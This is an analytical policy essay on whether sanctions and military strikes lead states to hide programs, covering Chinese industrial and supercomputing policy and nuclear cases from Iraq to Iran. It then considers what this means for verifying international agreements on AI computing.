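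State support then grew. Boullenois, Black and Rosen found in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (2025) that the program continued under labels such as "high-quality growth" and "dual circulation". Tax benefits for innovation rose by an average of 28.8 percent a year between 2018 and 2022, to more than two and a half times their starting level. Blaugher and colleagues judged that by 2025 China had broadly met its targets in about half of the ten sectors. It did well in electric vehicles and ships but fell far short in semiconductors, where it supplied 16.6 percent of its own needs in 2020 against a goal of 50 percent. The U.S. Chamber's 2026 assessment describes Beijing as "doubling down" on industrial policy.

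Even the targets stayed public. Blaugher and colleagues note in a footnote that updated roadmaps appeared in 2019 and 2023, after the gag order, with revised goals for the original sectors and new goals for others. The 2023 roadmap's title refers to China's "manufacturing industry" instead of Made in China 2025. China dropped the name and the publicity around it, so the case is strong evidence that penalties can produce silence but almost no evidence that they lead governments to conceal programs. Boullenois and colleagues report "growing opacity" about China's technological capabilities, but they attribute it to national security concerns in general, not to the tariffs.

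### Hiding names in the Thousand Talents program

China began the Thousand Talents program in 2008, offering generous grants to recruit scientists from overseas, many of them Chinese-born. American investigators came to suspect that the program was a channel for taking technology. Under a Justice Department campaign called the China Initiative, prosecutors charged dozens of researchers, including the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber.

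In late 2018 the Chinese government ordered civil servants and recruiters not to mention the Thousand Talents Plan by name, although the program was still taking applications, according to a Financial Times report carried by BusinessDay. In the South China Morning Post's *China mutes volume on Thousand Talents Plan as US spy concerns rise*, a senior figure at a Beijing think tank close to the government said the authorities had ordered the accompanying deletions mainly because of the American reaction. Science (2022) reported that by January 2022 the lists of award winners and official mentions of the program had disappeared.

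Removing those lists went further than dropping a slogan. The lists named staff, and officials probably removed them because investigators could use them to find people to question. In this case the penalty fell on people the program's own publicity had identified.

The replacement program was quiet from the start. Reuters' *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs* (2023) identified it as Qiming, or Enlightenment, which the industry ministry runs. Qiming does not publicize its award winners, and central government websites do not mention it. Reuters traced it by reviewing more than 500 government documents from 2019 to 2023 and finding over a dozen recruiters' advertisements on sites such as LinkedIn. One Beijing university named a Qiming recipient on its website. The small city of Zhuji reported more than 200 applicants for talent programs, mainly Qiming, and said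 only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had returned to China.

A government cannot completely hide a program that has to attract thousands of strangers through local governments and headhunters. But Reuters could not determine how many people Qiming had recruited, which complete lists of winners would have shown.

### Military-civil fusion before and after sanctions

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian companies and research to strengthen its armed forces. The government promoted it heavily in the mid-2010s with policy documents and trade fairs. American officials began citing the policy as a reason to distrust Chinese technology companies. In November 2020, the Trump administration named 31 companies as contributors to the policy and barred Americans from buying their shares.

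The official silence came before those sanctions. *National Strategic Integration* (Cheung, 2023) dates the censorship of the term to 2019. Ho's *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* notes that the term was missing in 2020 from the premier's annual report to the legislature, which had included it since 2014. The five-year plan published in 2016 used the phrase at least ten times, and the next one did not use it at all. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, said in The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) that American officials had deliberately talked about the policy more: "We made it radioactive, and in their discourse, they went into retreat." Criticism seems to have been enough to cause the silence this time, perhaps because the tariffs had already shown what could follow it.

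China kept its goals. Defense One's *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) compared the Party's October 2020 recommendations for the next five-year plan with earlier fusion documents and found the same long-term aim in different words. It also found that from about June 2020 China's statistics bureau was collecting data on fusion in key provinces but would not publish the results, for national security reasons. Withholding the data concealed more than changing the wording did, because the figures would have shown outsiders how well the policy was working.

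Some companies also hid their connection to the policy. The Wire China examined shareholder reports from companies backed by the National Military-Civilian Fusion Industry Investment Fund and found that at least 18 listed companies had deleted the characters for "military-civil fusion" from the fund's name or replaced them with asterisks. Tobin thought the aim was to make such companies harder for the US government to detect. The concealment was clumsy, because the altered name matched no registered company in China and a careful reader would wonder why. But it shows how penalizing companies gives them their own reason to hide a source of money, regardless of what ministers say in speeches.

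Cheung thinks the government applied the lesson to a successor policy, national strategic integration, which joins civilian, military and security planning more tightly. Xi Jinping first mentioned it in 2017. Five major Chinese media and defence outlets together averaged fewer than 20 mentions a year until 2021, then ran 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi had raised it in two prominent speeches. Cheung thinks it more likely that the authorities had wanted to avoid foreign attention than that the idea had failed to catch on. The jump in 2023 suggests that leaders can't stay quiet indefinitely about a policy they want a large bureaucracy to carry out.

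### The missing supercomputers

Of these cases, supercomputers are the closest to AI, and the information that disappeared was about capability. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993 and now appears every June and November. Operators enter by running a standard calculation called the Linpack benchmark and submitting the result, so each entry shows how fast a machine has actually run.

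The United States restricted Chinese access to Intel processors in 2015. In 2017 China had 202 machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, against 143 for the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. The United States imposed broader export restrictions in 2019 and 2022, and by 2022 it had blacklisted at least 12 Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing. In the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, a Chinese scientist in the field said that submissions to the list had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions. The article also quotes a warning in the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, that companies that excelled on the list might face harsher sanctions. Chinese colleagues told Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500, that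 they were not permitted to submit results.

Sources date China's withdrawal from the list anywhere from 2017 to 2023, most likely because China withheld its best machines before the rest. In mid-2022 it still had 173 systems on the list, more than any other country, but its three new exascale prototypes, designed to perform a quintillion calculations per second, were absent. Outsiders knew these machines existed but could not tell how fast they were. China's own list of its top 100 computers omitted them too, according to insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025), so China was doing more than boycotting a foreign ranking.

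Fear of sanctions only partly explains why China reported fewer machines. Export restrictions also made advanced chips harder to get, so China may have had fewer new machines to report. DIGITIMES links the decline in machines from the Chinese manufacturer Inspur partly to the company's blacklisting in March 2023. Many operators also stay off the list without facing any threat. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that most of the big American cloud companies do not compete for places, and cites researchers who think xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than the top US government machine. China's case differs because its laboratories had competed enthusiastically for years and Chinese scientists themselves gave American pressure as the reason for stopping.

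China returned to the TOP500 ranking in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that debuted in first place at 2.198 exaflops, or quintillions of calculations per second, ahead of El Capitan in California at 1.809. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives LineShine's processor design, number of cores and power consumption, the kind of detail China had withheld about its earlier exascale machines. Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research firm, told Reuters that the surprise was that China had submitted the machine and wanted the recognition, not the machine's speed.

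Disclosure had probably become less risky. LineShine runs on Chinese-designed processors, so its builders had less to lose from another American restriction on chips, and they had more to gain from publicity. The Global Times' *Chinese supercomputer returns to the world's top spot, sending multiple signals* (2026) celebrates the machine as proof that China can build a leading supercomputer entirely from domestic technology. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California viewed the disclosure less charitably, as an attempt to persuade the world that export controls are useless.

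This openness was selective. LineShine has no advanced AI chips and ranked only fourth on a test closer to AI work, so its entry revealed little about China's capacity to train AI models. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that China had 18 systems on the list in November 2026, against 163 for the United States. Some of China's fall from 173 must come from faster machines pushing old ones off the list, so the drop does not measure how many systems China is hiding. But China's behaviour resembles that of the salesman in Milgrom's model, who presents the most favourable facts and leaves customers to guess the rest.

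The supercomputer case provides little evidence about threats triggered by declarations, because the United States restricted organisations for building powerful machines, not for announcing ambitions. It is better evidence about threats against capability. Chinese laboratories withheld their benchmark scores when a good score could attract a penalty, which counts as program concealment under the definition used here, though only of results.

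### Other explanations for the silence

Silence about Made in China 2025 could never have removed all the grounds for the tariffs, because USTR objected to China's conduct as well as its words. But if declarations alone triggered a threat, a state could escape it completely by saying nothing. Chinese officials went silent even when doing so gave them little protection, and they would presumably do so more readily if it gave them a lot.

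The slogan's decline probably had domestic causes too. Chinese coverage of Made in China 2025 had peaked in late 2015, more than two years before the tariffs, and the policy's aims later expanded. Mischer's *Made in China 2025* describes a shift from upgrading ten sectors to self-reliance across all of industry, which Xi presented under a new phrase, "New Productive Forces", in 2023. These changes help explain why the old phrase never fully returned, but not why coverage stopped almost overnight during a trade dispute or why propaganda officials had to order the halt.

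Economic penalties may be a poor guide to military ones. A 25 percent tariff on $50 billion of goods comes to at most $12.5 billion a year, which China could absorb, while an attack on its largest datacenters could cost far more. All else equal, a greater loss should make a government's silence about its plans more attractive. But a government that expects an attack may also abandon the program or arm itself to defend it. A tariff hardly forces those choices, so weapons programs offer better evidence about them.

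The United States also gave written reasons for its penalties, so Chinese officials could see which document had prompted them. A state facing covert sabotage might have to guess the reason, and could respond by hiding more than it needed to.

These cases are on record because journalists and researchers managed to trace the programs after the names disappeared. A program that vanished completely would not be among them, so the finding that analysts could still follow the policy partly reflects which policies they were able to study. The four cases are also not independent tests, since they all involve the same government and the same rival over roughly the same decade.

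Analysts also knew which Made in China 2025 subsidies, funds and industries to watch after 2018 because the Green Book had listed them in 2015. Cheung expects few if any official policy documents on national strategic integration, so analysts tracking that policy may have much less to start from.

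## Did threats and strikes drive weapons programs into hiding?

A government that fears bombing has more to lose than one that fears tariffs, and governments with nuclear programs have repeatedly feared bombing since the 1970s. Iraq after 1981 and Iran since 2025 let outsiders see much less of their programs once they had been attacked, while Libya in 2003 and Iraq in 2002 gave outsiders more access when threatened.

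### Two accounts of why states hide

The first five nuclear powers all tested bombs and came to acknowledge their arsenals. In *Opaque nuclear proliferation*, Cohen and Frankel (1990) tried to explain why Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa behaved differently. A government with an opaque program does not test weapons, denies having them and threatens nobody with them. It publishes no doctrine for their use and discourages public debate, while a small group cut off from the rest of the state runs the work. India did set off a device in 1974, but called it peaceful. Foreign governments may know that the weapons exist. Cohen and Frankel attribute this behaviour to outside pressure. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned most countries against new nuclear powers, a state that wanted a bomb would suffer much less if it did not admit to having one.

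Israel's bargain with the United States is the closest nuclear parallel to a threat triggered by declarations. American scientists visited Israel's reactor at Dimona several times between 1961 and 1969 to look for weapons work. In September 1969, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a bomb, and that Washington would stop pressing it to give up its program. In memos from that summer, American officials were ready to settle for keeping Israel's weapons from becoming an established public fact. The United States objected more to an announcement than to the weapons themselves. It got Israel's silence but lost its inspections, which ended as part of the deal and not because Israel feared an American attack.

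Pakistan had a similar incentive. From 1985 an American law made aid conditional on the president certifying every year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents signed the certificates until 1989 despite growing evidence about the program, and a public announcement from Pakistan would have made further certification impossible.

Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) treats hiding as one of four routes to nuclear weapons. Hedgers develop the ability to make a bomb without deciding to make one. Sprinters build one as fast as they can, and sheltered pursuers rely on a superpower that tolerates their program. Hiders try to keep their work secret until they can present the world with a finished weapon. A review from NDU Press (2024) describes Narang's theory as a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about the threats a state faces, its alliances, its domestic politics, its vulnerability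 to intervention and whether a superpower protects it. In this tree, a state ends up hiding when it has decided to build a bomb, fears that others could stop it and has no superpower to shield it.

Cohen and Frankel describe weapons programs that states don't acknowledge, while Narang's hiders try to keep anyone from knowing their programs exist. This is roughly the difference between silence and program concealment. Cohen and Frankel classify Israel as opaque, but Narang classifies it as a sheltered pursuer because American tolerance meant it did not have to keep the whole program secret.

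States that hid their weapons programs have rarely built a bomb. In Narang's account, South Africa is the only one that succeeded. It built six bombs, dismantled them and disclosed the program in 1993. Yet a Soviet satellite had spotted its test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977, and foreign pressure stopped the test. Taiwan's program ended in 1988 after one of its senior nuclear scientists, who had been informing the CIA, defected to the United States.

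Despite this record, hiding can keep outsiders from detecting a program. A program can stay hidden for a decade and still collapse for technical reasons or because of a war, and verification is concerned with those ten years. Narang's count also leaves out any program that nobody has discovered.

The five cases below differ in what set off the threat and in what outsiders could see before and after it.

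| Case | Visible before | What the threat responded to | Visible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | A reactor open to inspectors | The reactor | Declared sites, but almost nothing of a new secret program |
| India, 1995–98 | Preparations for a nuclear test | A test | No warning of the 1998 tests, which India then announced |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Enrichment plants and uranium stocks | The plants, the stocks and suspected weapons work | One power station |
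| Libya, 2003 | A research reactor and some secret purchases | Suspected weapons programs | The whole nuclear program |
| Iraq, 2002 | Very little on the ground since 1998 | Suspected weapons and the refusal of inspections | More than 400 sites |

### Iraq after 1981

Osirak was a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Saboteurs, widely thought to be Israeli, damaged its core in a French warehouse in 1979, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it started operating.

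Iraq had not hidden its Osirak reactor. French technicians worked there, and it was subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* describes the Iraqi program then as drifting and the reactor as poorly suited to weapons work.

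*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes from Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 invasion that the attack triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq to try enriching uranium, which was harder and slower than making plutonium in a reactor. Iraq did this partly with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned. Few foreign analysts were looking for such an old technology, and its buildings could pass for ordinary industry.

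IAEA inspectors visited Iraq throughout the 1980s and reported no violations. They went only to places Iraq had declared, and some of the secret work took place at the same complex in buildings they did not enter. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors who arrived after the war found more than 20. Braut-Hegghammer judges that by then Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability, despite a decade of gross inefficiency.

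The attack was probably not the only reason for this. Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran, which also had a nuclear program, and Saddam Hussein might have wanted a bomb anyway. But the case that the attack led Iraq to hide its program is stronger than the case that it made Saddam want a bomb, since even a leader who had always wanted one had learned in 1981 not to build the facilities for it where Israel could see them.

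A strike can also make the attacker less watchful. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can push a weapons program underground and create a false sense of security. A government that has just destroyed the only facility it knew about may see little reason to search for others.

### India in 1995 and 1998

Under American law, India faced sanctions if it tested a nuclear weapon. In late 1995 American satellites photographed activity at Pokhran, India's test site in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, confronted Indian officials with the evidence, the story reached the newspapers, and no test took place. Historians disagree about whether India's prime minister had decided to test, so the warning may not have been what prevented one.

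The confrontation also taught Indian engineers what the satellites could see. When they prepared again in 1998, they worked largely at night, put heavy equipment back in its usual place before dawn, covered their cables and wore army uniforms to look like the site's normal staff. India set off five devices on 11 and 13 May. American analysts had missed the preparations, and some images that might have alerted them went unexamined until after the first explosions.

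India concealed only its preparations for a test, and only for weeks. It announced the test the same day and accepted the sanctions. The case is better evidence of a drawback of using intelligence to deter than of threats driving programs into hiding. To convince a rival that it has been caught, a government may have to show what it knows, and the rival can then work out how to avoid detection next time. Washington gained at most two and a half years without a test, and lost its ability to detect preparations for the next one.

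India's politicians had been more open than its engineers. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which took office in March 1998, had promised in its election manifesto to exercise the option to acquire nuclear weapons. An American inquiry led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that analysts had wrongly assumed the new government would weigh the drawbacks of testing as the US government did.

### Iran since June 2025

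According to USIP's *Iran and the IAEA*, an opposition group revealed in August 2002 that Iran was hiding two nuclear plants, at Natanz and Arak. Iran at first responded by giving inspectors more access than the rules required, including visits to non-nuclear sites.

By 2025 inspectors knew Iran's declared program in detail. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that they made hundreds of inspections a year, totaling more than 1,000 person-days. Before the June attacks they had verified 125 operating cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, containing more than 20,000 machines in all at three enrichment plants.

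Inspectors' access had already shrunk by then. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, and an assassination widely attributed to Israel killed Iran's best-known nuclear scientist in November 2020. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law ending the additional inspections Iran had accepted under the agreement, and they stopped in February 2021. Sanctions and the killing both came before the inspections ended, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

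On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the other three plants. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

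UN News (2025) reports that Iran's lawmakers voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The law bars cooperation until the safety of Iran's nuclear facilities can be guaranteed, according to The Express Tribune (2025). The last inspectors then left the country.

Inspectors quickly regained some access. On 9 September 2025, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would work after the attacks. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. In March 2026, the IAEA (2026) told its board that this pattern had continued until a second war began on 28 February. The agency stopped all fieldwork in Iran after that war began.

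Inspectors resumed work in early June 2026, but only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA (2026) said then that it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for almost a year. If Iran enriched it further, that would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's yardstick, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of the material's location that inspectors keep using seals, cameras and regular counts. Inspectors who later count the material in a tunnel may not be able to tell whether anybody removed some of it in the meantime.

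Diplomacy has not restored access. *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (Reuters, 2026) reported in late June that the two sides had signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead. Iran let nobody into the bombed sites in the following months. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the agency had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

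Iranian officials say they are protecting the sites, not hiding them. In August Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded an agreed procedure for inspecting facilities in wartime, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). By late November he also wanted the IAEA to condemn the attacks. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Tehran sees pressure for inspections during a war as an attempt to gather intelligence for further strikes, and has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel.

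The United States, Britain, France and Germany reject this. In a joint statement, published as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they say that there is no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out and that Iran cannot suspend its legal obligations.

Iran may be sincere in its explanation and still be concealing the uranium. If its leaders expect another attack, they have good reason to keep the location secret, whether they want the uranium for a bomb or as a bargaining chip. Access is also valuable in negotiations, and Iran has tied nuclear talks to the end of the war and of an American naval blockade. Its refusal to grant access is therefore weak evidence of whether it has resumed weapons work.

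Other sources of information remain. The American director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enriching uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. But the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) lists several places besides Isfahan where uranium might be buried, including Fordow and a tunnel site near Natanz. Satellite images can show activity at the entrances but not how much uranium is inside.

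### When pressure brought inspectors in

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 and let inspectors visit its research reactor. From the 1990s, it secretly bought centrifuge equipment and a bomb design from Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network. Western intelligence agencies knew about some of these purchases.

Libyan envoys approached Britain in March 2003, as American and British forces prepared to invade Iraq. That October, during the secret talks, the United States and its partners intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programs. It let in the IAEA as well as American and British experts, who shipped much of the equipment to Tennessee within weeks. Libya's disclosures also exposed many of Khan's other dealings.

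The invasion of Iraq may have frightened Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, but Libya had been trying to escape sanctions for years and had offered to discuss its weapons as early as 1999. Britain and the United States gave it a reason to give up its weapons program by promising better relations, and Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004. The program had also made little progress, and much of the equipment was still in crates.

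The promise stopped protecting Gaddafi in 2011, when NATO aircraft intervened in Libya's civil war. Rebels killed him that October. North Korea's government had already cited Libya as proof that disarming invites attack. A state that later receives a similar offer may therefore doubt that it will last, even if the governments making it are sincere.

In Iraq's second case, UN inspectors again lost access. They left in December 1998, hours before American and British aircraft started a four-day bombing campaign, and Iraq refused to let them back for almost four years. Iraq accused them of spying, a charge given some support by press reports in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

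Iraq reversed its position on inspections on 16 September 2002, four days after President George W. Bush challenged the United Nations to act. Inspections resumed on 27 November, backed by a Security Council resolution that threatened "serious consequences" and by a growing American force in the region. In less than four months, UN inspectors visited more than 400 sites, and an IAEA team found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear program.

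The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003. Iraq had not cooperated fully with inspectors, especially over private interviews with scientists, and the US government did not trust its cooperation. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iranian officials probably remember that letting inspectors in did not protect Iraq.

### Why some governments opened up

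Fear of attack does not explain why some countries opened their weapons programs to inspectors and others hid them, because Iraq in 2002 feared an attack at least as much as Iran did in 2026. Existing inspections do not explain the difference either. Inspectors had access to Iraq's Osirak reactor and knew Iran's enrichment plants better than almost any others in the world, yet both countries shut inspectors out of their most important work after being bombed. Libya, which opened up most completely, had been hiding nearly everything that mattered.

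Each government's choice depended more on what it expected to gain by opening up. Refusing inspectors in late 2002 would have made war almost certain, so Iraq had little to lose by admitting them, even without a promise of safety. Libya had such a promise, and it volunteered documents and equipment that inspectors might never have found. Iranian officials argue that inspections would help their enemies choose targets. If they believe this, they have a reason to conceal, because hiding seems to them to lower the risk of attack.

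The effect of a threat also depends on whether a strike has already happened. The threats that led to more access for inspectors gave the target a way to avoid what it feared. After an attack on a site that inspectors were already visiting, it is hard to persuade the target that letting inspectors back will prevent another strike. Iran's partial return to inspections in late 2025 fits this explanation, since it readmitted inspectors to undamaged sites but not to bombed ones. But the bombed sites also held the enriched uranium, which Iran would have had most reason to guard in any case.

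Five cases are too few to settle the question, and each has more than one plausible explanation. Libya and Iraq in 2002 also had far less to reveal than Iraq did in the late 1980s, and a government with an unfinished program or none at all gives up less by letting inspectors in.

### From reactors to AI

The Iraqi case suggests that an attack on a conspicuous facility can push a program towards methods that are slower but harder to see. An AI developer that lost one huge datacenter might spread its computing across smaller sites, or put more effort into research that needs fewer chips. We can't infer from nuclear history how well this would work, because that depends on the technology. The largest AI datacenters would be harder to disguise than calutrons, which Iraq could hide in anonymous factories.

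India's experience applies more directly. A state that follows MAIM and warns a rival off an intelligence recursion would need to show that it knew about the project. If it learned of the project from an informant or a compromised network, it could lose that source by giving the warning. Any state asked to reveal where its AI chips are while a rival was threatening to destroy them would also share Iran's fear that inspectors might help an attacker choose targets.

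The states most likely to attempt superintelligence do not resemble Narang's hiders. The Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb*, a review of Narang's book, describes sprinters, including the United States and Russia, as too large or advanced for outsiders to stop. By that reasoning, the United States and China could race for superintelligence without hiding. MAIM rests on the opposite premise, that a cyberattack could spoil a training run even in a superpower. If that is right, both countries would become vulnerable in the way that leads states to hide in Narang's theory, and neither would have a stronger power to shelter it.

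AI programs are also more commercial than nuclear weapons programs. A company that sells AI models has to describe them to customers, and Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the standards and testing practices for such technologies are already partly public. A government would find it harder to hide a whole industry than to hide nuclear work in a tunnel, but this would not apply to a secret project inside a public company.

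Inspectors in Iran could name the plants and give the weight of the missing uranium because they had kept count for more than 20 years. No international agency has a comparable record of AI programs, and a trained model is easier to copy than uranium is to enrich. If a government hid part of its AI work, outsiders might not be able to tell that anything was missing.

None of the five threats was a response to what a government had said. Israel bombed a reactor, Washington threatened to punish a test, and the pressure on Libya and on Iraq in 2002 concerned suspected weapons. These cases support the claim that attacking facilities can drive programs into hiding, at least when openness offers no protection. The best nuclear evidence for the claim about declarations is the 1969 bargain, in which Israel stayed silent about a reactor that everyone knew existed.

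## What does verification lose when states stop declaring?

Verification compares what a state reports having with what other states can find out, and inspectors investigate the differences. Nobody keeps a record of AI programs like the one inspectors had of Iran's uranium, but several research groups have designed agreements that would create one.

### Inventories and inspections

One of the fullest designs comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese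 company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model, so the ban would cover models as large as those companies were already training in 2025.

Each member would start by giving the coalition an inventory of its AI chips, with their locations and uses. Arms-control specialists also call this a declaration, but a government can file a complete inventory without announcing what it hopes to achieve with AI.

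Inspectors would then visit the listed chips, while intelligence agencies used sales records, satellite images, power consumption and informers to look for others. Nobody would be allowed to gather more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored sites. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, would take five years to reach the banned amount of computation.

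New chips are easier to follow than old ones because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site without relying on the buyer's honesty.

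Checking what the chips do is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a way to tap the cables of a listed cluster with passive optical splitters, so inspectors can later compare fingerprints of the traffic with the work the operator reported. A gateway would remove messages hidden in the timing or formatting of the data. The aim is to stop anyone smuggling out the results of undisclosed work. Neither side would have to trust a processor built by the other. But the device has to be attached to a cluster inspectors already know about.

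An agreement might also restrict research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that the organisations most capable of banned research would have to identify themselves and accept monitoring. They might host full-time auditors, let an AI system review their code, and submit statements from five or more employees in different divisions that no banned work was under way.

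Inspectors can then look for inconsistencies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. Inspectors could also compare a datacenter's plans with the finished building to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. If they suspected an unlisted site, they might demand to see it at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members that right, though Scher notes that none has ever used it.

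If an agreement requires states to list their large datacenters, a satellite photograph of an unlisted one shows that the state has broken the agreement, whatever the machines inside are doing. Without a list, the same photograph shows only that the state has another datacenter.

| Step | If a state is silent about its goals but files a true inventory | If a state leaves part of its program out of the inventory |
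|---|---|---|
| Locating existing chips | No loss | Others have to find the missing sites themselves |
| Tracking new chips | No loss | Manufacturers' records cover legal sales but not smuggling |
| Monitoring use | Inspectors can check the work but know less about what it is for | Inspectors see only the work at listed sites |
| Pursuing discrepancies | Fewer stated aims to compare with the evidence | No entry to compare with the evidence |

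Silence about goals would do only modest damage to verification under an agreement that obliged states to file inventories. It does more damage now because no such agreement exists, so foreign analysts have to rely on public statements, satellites and spying.

Silence could also weaken Scher's suggestion that world leaders publicly tell their officials that joining a covert AI project is a serious offence, even under orders. Such a statement might encourage informers, but a government that avoids all mention of superintelligence can hardly make it.

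### The chance of finding hidden computing

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well each part of an agreement would work as dangerous AI came to need less computing power. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. One satellite-image classifier found every datacenter in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites need distinctive cooling towers, while small ones can use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and offices.

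The last column of this table compares their size categories with the limit in the MIRI draft, at the speed per chip given above.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power | Can satellites identify it if nobody hides it? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Yes | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Rarely | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 10 months |

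A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore break the limit within a month. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in a state that actively hid its work, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They warn that their 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends adding informers, interviews and analysis of power grids, the last because 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

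Counting chips instead of buildings is another way to estimate what is hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a more optimistic estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million unaccounted for.

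According to a passage quoted in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026), a competent Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80 percent confidence interval, and the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

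Smuggling offers some evidence of how much computing power an inventory could miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial datacenters rather than secret military projects, but their owners would still have a reason to leave them out of an inventory, since listing them could expose a smuggling operation.

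A hidden project with a few hundred thousand chips could exceed a 10^24 FLOP limit within hours, but it would still be far smaller than an open national effort. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the research computing. That would give informers and inspectors more time to find the hidden project.

A secret program also becomes easier to detect as it adds sites and runs longer. Suppose it has ten sites, each with a 5 percent chance of discovery in a year. If the chances are independent, searchers have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that year. If each site has a 30 percent chance, that rises to 97 percent. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* similarly concludes that a combination of methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. Koopmanschap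 and Barten are less confident, but they were asking whether any one site could escape notice, and a large operation has many chances to make a mistake.

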